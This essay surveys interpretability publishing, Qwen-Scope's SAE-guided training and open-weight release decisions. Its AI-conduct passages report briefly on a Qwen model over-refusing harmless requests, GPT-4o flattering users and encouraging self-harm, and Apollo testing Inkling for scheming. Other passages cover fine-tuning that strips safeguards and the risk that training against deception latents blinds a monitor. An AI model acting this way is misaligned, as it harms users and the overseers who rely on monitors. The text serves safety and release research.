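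H3 itself did not last. In later experiments, it failed at associative recall, although it had passed the 2022 version. Hyena, a successor whose paper also credited interpretability research, failed too. But Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, developed Mamba with Albert Gu in 2023. Mamba performs about as well as transformers of similar size, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) lists H3 among the work that led to it. AI21 and IBM have since released models that mix Mamba layers with attention, as the H3 hybrid did. The line of research therefore survived scaling, which weakens LawrenceC's reply. Safety researchers also benefited, because existing interpretability tools worked well on Mamba in the 2024 paper's tests on the John-and-Mary task.

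### The 2023 debate about publishing

Hobbhahn and LawrenceC wanted researchers to judge each project by how much it would help alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) compared with capabilities. They proposed that researchers show risky work to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. They rated fundamental insights into how networks function as the riskiest work, and probes and further examples of known mechanisms as the safest. They advised caution because nobody can withdraw a published idea and because a few findings have most of the impact. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm therefore has little evidence about whether a major one would be safe.

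This rule is hard to apply to the research on induction heads, which prompted the debate. The finding was a fundamental insight, which suggests withholding it. But Connor Kissane partly replicated the work with TransformerLens, and newcomers could not have learned from it if Anthropic had kept it private.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected researchers to come across serious capability improvements before they understood models well enough to make them safe, and thought they would need to stop publishing before then. He proposed a cross-organisation network whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to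 use them to advance capabilities.

Lucius, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and LawrenceC collected, gave a reason to expect interpretability research to speed up capabilities. In his view, aligning a language model probably requires understanding it well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and anyone who could do that could probably also design much better models.

Soares's network would have to decide whether to include researchers from Anthropic. A commenter on Hobbhahn and LawrenceC's post described Anthropic as the biggest publisher of interpretability research, so excluding its researchers would leave out much of the field. But Anthropic also builds some of the most capable models, and if its researchers joined, the network would depend on them to withhold useful findings from their own colleagues.

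*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) suggested choosing safer topics instead, such as a model's values rather than its planning. However, its main example of the danger, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla research, is weak. That research worked out how large a model to train with a given amount of computing power by training many models of different sizes, without needing to look inside any of them.

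Among those who favoured openness, Stephen Casper observed that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse. Nanda thought interpretability had hardly affected capabilities so far and that "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard. He argued that if a project would be harmful to publish, the researcher should usually have chosen a different one. Another commenter noted that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so publishing was likely to help safety more.

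Openness also brings more people into interpretability research. A commenter who has mathematics students at the University of Melbourne pointed out that academics will publish something anyway, and that if they don't work on interpretability, they often do ordinary capabilities research. The same commenter admitted that these recruits would be drawn to work that serves both safety and capabilities. A reply to Soares stressed that interpretability is partly software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The error that outsiders found in the PolyPythias release supports this, since a small trusted circle might have missed it.

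The track record offers limited reassurance that interpretability research won't speed up capabilities. Several people on both sides, including Nanda, said it had done little for capabilities because researchers were not yet good at it, and that the same weakness limited its value for safety. If the methods improve, the record will be a poor guide to their effects. The record also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes informal studies of attention and credits them with many fundamental improvements to models. The arguments about recruitment and better software are stronger because they don't assume that the research will stay useless to developers.

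The best-known example of a company holding back papers has little to do with this debate. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former employees, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, the company delays research it considers strategic by six months. A former researcher complained that the company now cared more about its products than publishing for the public good. The policy applies to research in general, and Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

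### Qwen-Scope: interpretability as a development tool

H3's designers borrowed an idea from interpretability. The team behind Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, went further and used SAEs directly to improve models. In May 2026 it released 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, covering every layer of each. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability should become a practical way of "controlling, auditing, and improving" language models. They also relied on open research, avoiding dead latents with a technique from OpenAI's published paper on the GPT-4 SAE.

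One experiment dealt with language switching, in which a model answers an English question but slips into Chinese partway through. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model good answers and never explicitly penalises a switch. Deng and colleagues first found latents that were much more active on Chinese than on other languages. The encoder's values for these latents rose in the tokens just before a switch, and subtracting their directions made switches rarer. The team then added a penalty to the training loss:

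total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, f_s(x) − α)

Here f_s(x) is the value the encoder computes for Chinese latent s before setting small values to zero, and α is that latent's usual value for the language of the text. The average covers only non-Chinese text, so the model can still write Chinese when it should. Deng and colleagues did the same for Russian and Korean. With the larger of their two training sets, they measured the following shares of answers containing an unwanted language.

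| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43% | 0.07% |

These are large relative reductions in a rare fault. The SAE penalty helped least with Chinese in the 8B model, where both comparison methods reached 0.70%. General ability changed little overall. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the smaller dataset, training with the SAE penalty lowered the 8B model's score by about 2 points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and raised it by 2.4 points on HumanEval, a programming test.

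The other experiment addressed endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck producing the same text. Penalising the latents for endless repetition would have backfired, because they are also active when a model properly repeats something, such as a question the user asked it to quote. Deng and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training favours those with higher rewards. Because the model seldom repeats itself endlessly on its own, they steered one answer in each group towards repetition to give it an example to learn to avoid.

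Deng and colleagues tried this on models of 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and checked each on about 10,000 other prompts. Repetition fell quickly to a very low level in all three, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. These results appear in graphs, without exact rates. On MGSM, a mathematics test in several languages, the largest model's score rose from 76.56% to 82.40%, compared with 77.64% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its score for following instructions fell slightly.

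In these experiments, SAEs were better at removing faults than at adding ability. The apparent capability gain on MGSM may only mean that the model got stuck less often before reaching an answer, though Deng and colleagues did not test this. They had earlier tried steering the model towards better answers for it to learn from, but steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning.

Fixing such faults makes a model more reliable, which users and safety researchers both want, but it also makes the product more competitive. The same is true even of the experiment that Deng and colleagues describe as safety training. They compared training on 8,000 existing safety examples with training on a mix in which half the examples were new, written to activate safety-related latents that the existing data had missed. The mix raised their combined safety score from 71.75 to 77.75 because the model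 refused far fewer harmless requests, 20.5% instead of 34.5%, which makes it more useful. It did not make the model harder to misuse, since the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

Qwen-Scope is therefore evidence against the claim that interpretability has almost no capabilities externalities, though the effects so far are small. Nanda predicted in 2023 that using interpretability to steer training would help both capabilities and alignment. He still thought it was important to test, partly to learn whether such training breaks the interpretability tools. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC worried that developers might train models against the same tests that researchers use to detect deception. A model trained to keep its "Chinese" latents inactive might learn to write Chinese without them, which anyone could catch by looking for Chinese characters in the output,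 but there is no such easy check for deception. Deng and colleagues propose using their SAEs both to look for deception and to guide further training. A developer who used the same latents for both could end up with a monitor that no longer detects deception.

### Qwen's terms of use

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research does not yet offer sufficient safeguards against misuse. Unlike Goodfire, which removed harmful latents, the Qwen team relied on written terms in its model card. These forbid using interpretability tools "to interfere with model capabilities" for purposes other than scientific research. They also forbid producing or spreading harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent or discriminatory content. Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses permission to use the SAEs, and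 the project owner has the final say on what the terms mean.

Qwen could hardly enforce the ban against a private user. The SAEs are files that run on the user's own computer, so Qwen cannot see what people do with them, and ending someone's permission does not delete their copy. The ban is easier to enforce against a company that uses the SAEs openly, because Qwen could sue it or complain to the website that hosts its product. But such a company may struggle to tell what Qwen allows. The paper encourages developers to use SAEs to change how their models behave, and a business that did so to fix language switching might be interfering with a model's capabilities for a purpose other than scientific research.

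## Deciding whether to release model weights: gpt-oss and Inkling

Alibaba can't take back Qwen-Scope's SAEs, but an SAE is useless without the model it describes. Someone who downloads only a model's training code still has to pay for a training run, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Weights are the result of that run, so anyone who downloads them gets the model's abilities, including any dangerous ones.

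### What a developer gives up

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that releasing weights is irreversible. Hosting websites can delete a model, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use and share it. Closed models are easier to correct. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

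As with Qwen's SAEs, the developer can't see how people use the weights, whereas a company that runs a closed model can look for signs of abuse and ban the accounts responsible. Users can also run the model without any filters. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests puts the safeguard into the weights, but further training can remove it, sometimes by accident. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

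The largest language models are harder to misuse because running and retraining them takes expensive hardware and expertise. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

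### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

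Testing the model as released would not have answered the first question, because refusals can hide what a model knows. On one biology test it scored zero because it refused to reply. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as the attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They published the procedure only in outline and kept the altered models private.

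The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other three tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High.

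The version trained for hacking hardly improved. Its gains on professional-level exercises were within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from poor time management and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

To answer the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. On most biology tests, at least one of these models already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The exception was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, where gpt-oss beat all of them. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but the other models had not been given the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead. In a safety test, it is better to overestimate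 the risk than to underestimate it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might add a little biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier, and OpenAI released it.

That is fairly good evidence about what an attacker could have done in August 2025, but weaker evidence about later years, because the weights remain available while methods for getting more out of a model improve. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small, that their tools were basic and that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system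 is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Thinking Machines' decision on Inkling

The AI company Thinking Machines faced a similar decision in July 2026 with Inkling and Inkling-Small, which accept images and audio as well as text. Neither was among the most capable models of the time. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company therefore mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input might make harmful abilities easier to use.

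The company's own tests covered weapons and cyberattacks, other harmful requests, and harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with innocent ones that looked similar. Four outside organisations had early access:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI tried to get help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
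- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

None of them found that Inkling would meaningfully increase real-world risk, or that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned Inkling to produce versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models on the weapons and hacking tests, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

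Outsiders have less evidence about Inkling than about gpt-oss, because Thinking Machines reports its conclusions without scores. Its worst-case study also appears to have been milder than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained its model in the dangerous subjects themselves. This may not have mattered much in biology, where most of OpenAI's gains came from removing refusals and adding the browser. But one study of a different model is weak evidence that the same is true of Inkling.

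### Marginal risk and how it adds up

Both decisions relied on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that from existing models. EleutherAI reasoned similarly in 2021 when it argued that others would build large models anyway. The idea is sensible, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. But it is hard to apply, because developers have to agree on what to compare the new model with, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the release.

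Bengio and colleagues raise a further objection, which is that small increases compound. Suppose that ten developers each release a model that raises the total risk by 2%. (The figures are invented.) Each can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but together they give

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

or an increase of about 22%. After 35 such releases the risk has doubled. This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, as gpt-oss had by the time Thinking Machines assessed Inkling. The calculation doesn't apply to ten equivalent models, since an attacker who already has one gains little from the other nine. It applies when each model is slightly better than the last.

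Because of this problem, Wallace and colleagues recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold is a limit on absolute risk, since it doesn't change when other companies release stronger models. Thinking Machines named no such limit for Inkling, though it plans to publish conditions under which it would stop. Tse and colleagues argue that limits should be stricter for open weights than for closed models, because the developer of a closed model can still act after release. By that standard, it is only partly reassuring that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, a closed model.

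Open-weight models are improving fast. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on short tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

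Models' hacking abilities have also changed since OpenAI tested gpt-oss. In April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks without human guidance. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, keeping such a model closed gives defenders only a few months before attackers can get similar abilities. That delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing software.

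### Options between open and closed

A developer can use that time to widen access gradually. Thinking Machines proposes several stages, which need not end with releasing the weights. Each stage allows different safety research.

| Access | What outsiders can do | Safety research it permits | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Send inputs and read outputs | Looking for jailbreaks and harmful behaviour; finding software flaws before attackers do | Watch for abuse, add filters, ban users |
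| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on their own data, on the company's servers | Studying how training changes behaviour; building defensive models | The same, though users can do more harm |
| Internal access for vetted researchers | Examine activations and weights | Interpretability, steering and tests of how deep the safeguards go | Choose the researchers and set terms |
| Open weights | All of this on their own computers | All of this, by anyone, and replication years later | Almost nothing |

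Anthropic used the first stage with Mythos Preview, giving a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare their defences. Hosted fine-tuning suits people who want to adapt a model, such as a team that trains one to repair software. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to recommend this stage because it sells such a service, Tinker. But the safety argument is sound, because the company can stop a customer who misuses the service, which it can't do once the customer has the weights.

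For the kind of research that TransformerLens supports, neither stage is enough. Thinking Machines says that researchers had to study open weights directly to learn how shallow refusal training is. Access for vetted researchers would allow such work, but the company would decide who may check its claims, as with Goodfire's offer to share its removed latents on request. The company could also end the access, and then nobody could repeat the experiment. A developer who wants independent scrutiny would need to let researchers publish unfavourable results and to keep old versions available.

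Using these stages to learn how people would misuse open weights also requires the company to decide how much misuse to tolerate for the sake of the evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer would typically leave harmful fine-tuning unrestricted during such a trial, because blocking it would hide the behaviour the trial is supposed to reveal. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

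### Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to make the weights less dangerous. Refusal training teaches a model not to share what it knows, but an attacker who undoes that training recovers the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether a model that never learned dangerous material would be harder to misuse (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025).

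The researchers trained several models from scratch, all with the same architecture as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained one on all the text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. In the main phase of training, they removed every document that a keyword search flagged, about 8% of the total. In the shorter final phase, one version of the filter used a small classifier to put harmless documents back. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

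O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped items that other models could answer without seeing the question, and made a second version that did not show the model the choices together. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

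The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Each attack took less than a day on two graphics processors, so the extra computing would not deter a serious attacker, but O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of getting the data might. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and text on real weapons would be harder to assemble. The researchers did not test how much of this text an attacker would need.

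Filtering did not stop a model from using the answer when the researchers supplied it in a passage. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the topic, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both supplied the passage and retrained the model. Filtering seems better at keeping out precise scientific knowledge than at preventing general tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. The models were also small, so it is uncertain whether a much more capable one could work out the missing facts.

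OpenAI's experience suggests that the filter must be thorough. The company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but that left plenty to learn from, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. Casper and colleagues say that precise comparisons of such efforts are difficult because developers publish so little about what they filtered.

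O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, including the unfiltered one, which was weaker than existing open models of its size. Other researchers can therefore compare models that differ mainly in whether they were trained on the dangerous text, much as they can compare Pythia's altered training runs. The team withheld the documents that its filter had removed. Releasing the models but not these documents seems right, because if good data is the main obstacle to an attack, a ready-made collection would help attackers more than anything else in the project.

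### The 2026 positions

Open weights became the subject of a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones while the US government was considering action against such models. Microsoft led an open letter in their defence, dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

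The signatories argue that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and users can misuse them. This is true but doesn't show that open weights are safer. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would create many of the same problems as an open release, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, whereas an open release is certain to make the weights available to everyone.

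Anthropic did not sign. In a company statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but would exempt weaker ones such as those from universities. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from stricter treatment of open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

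Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* finds Anthropic's statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, the category that Anthropic praises may exclude the strongest open models, and Anthropic does not say in the statement what should happen to them if they fail the tests.

The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does, and in cybersecurity they have a reasonable case, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. Amodei doubts it, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that releasing models able to help people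 make bioweapons would cause many expected deaths unless measures such as screening DNA orders improve first. A single rule for all open weights would therefore fit poorly, because a model might be safe enough to release on cyber grounds but not on biological ones, and developers can't know without testing both.

Casper and colleagues want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. They examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, none mentioned staged release, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what an attacker could do by modifying the model. Others may have run such tests, but outsiders can't judge tests that weren't reported. Publishing every detail would also help attackers, which is why OpenAI gave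 only an outline of its test. Developers could still publish scores, test conditions and the attacker's assumed budget, which reveal much less about how to misuse a model and would let other researchers judge whether a claim of low marginal risk is justified.
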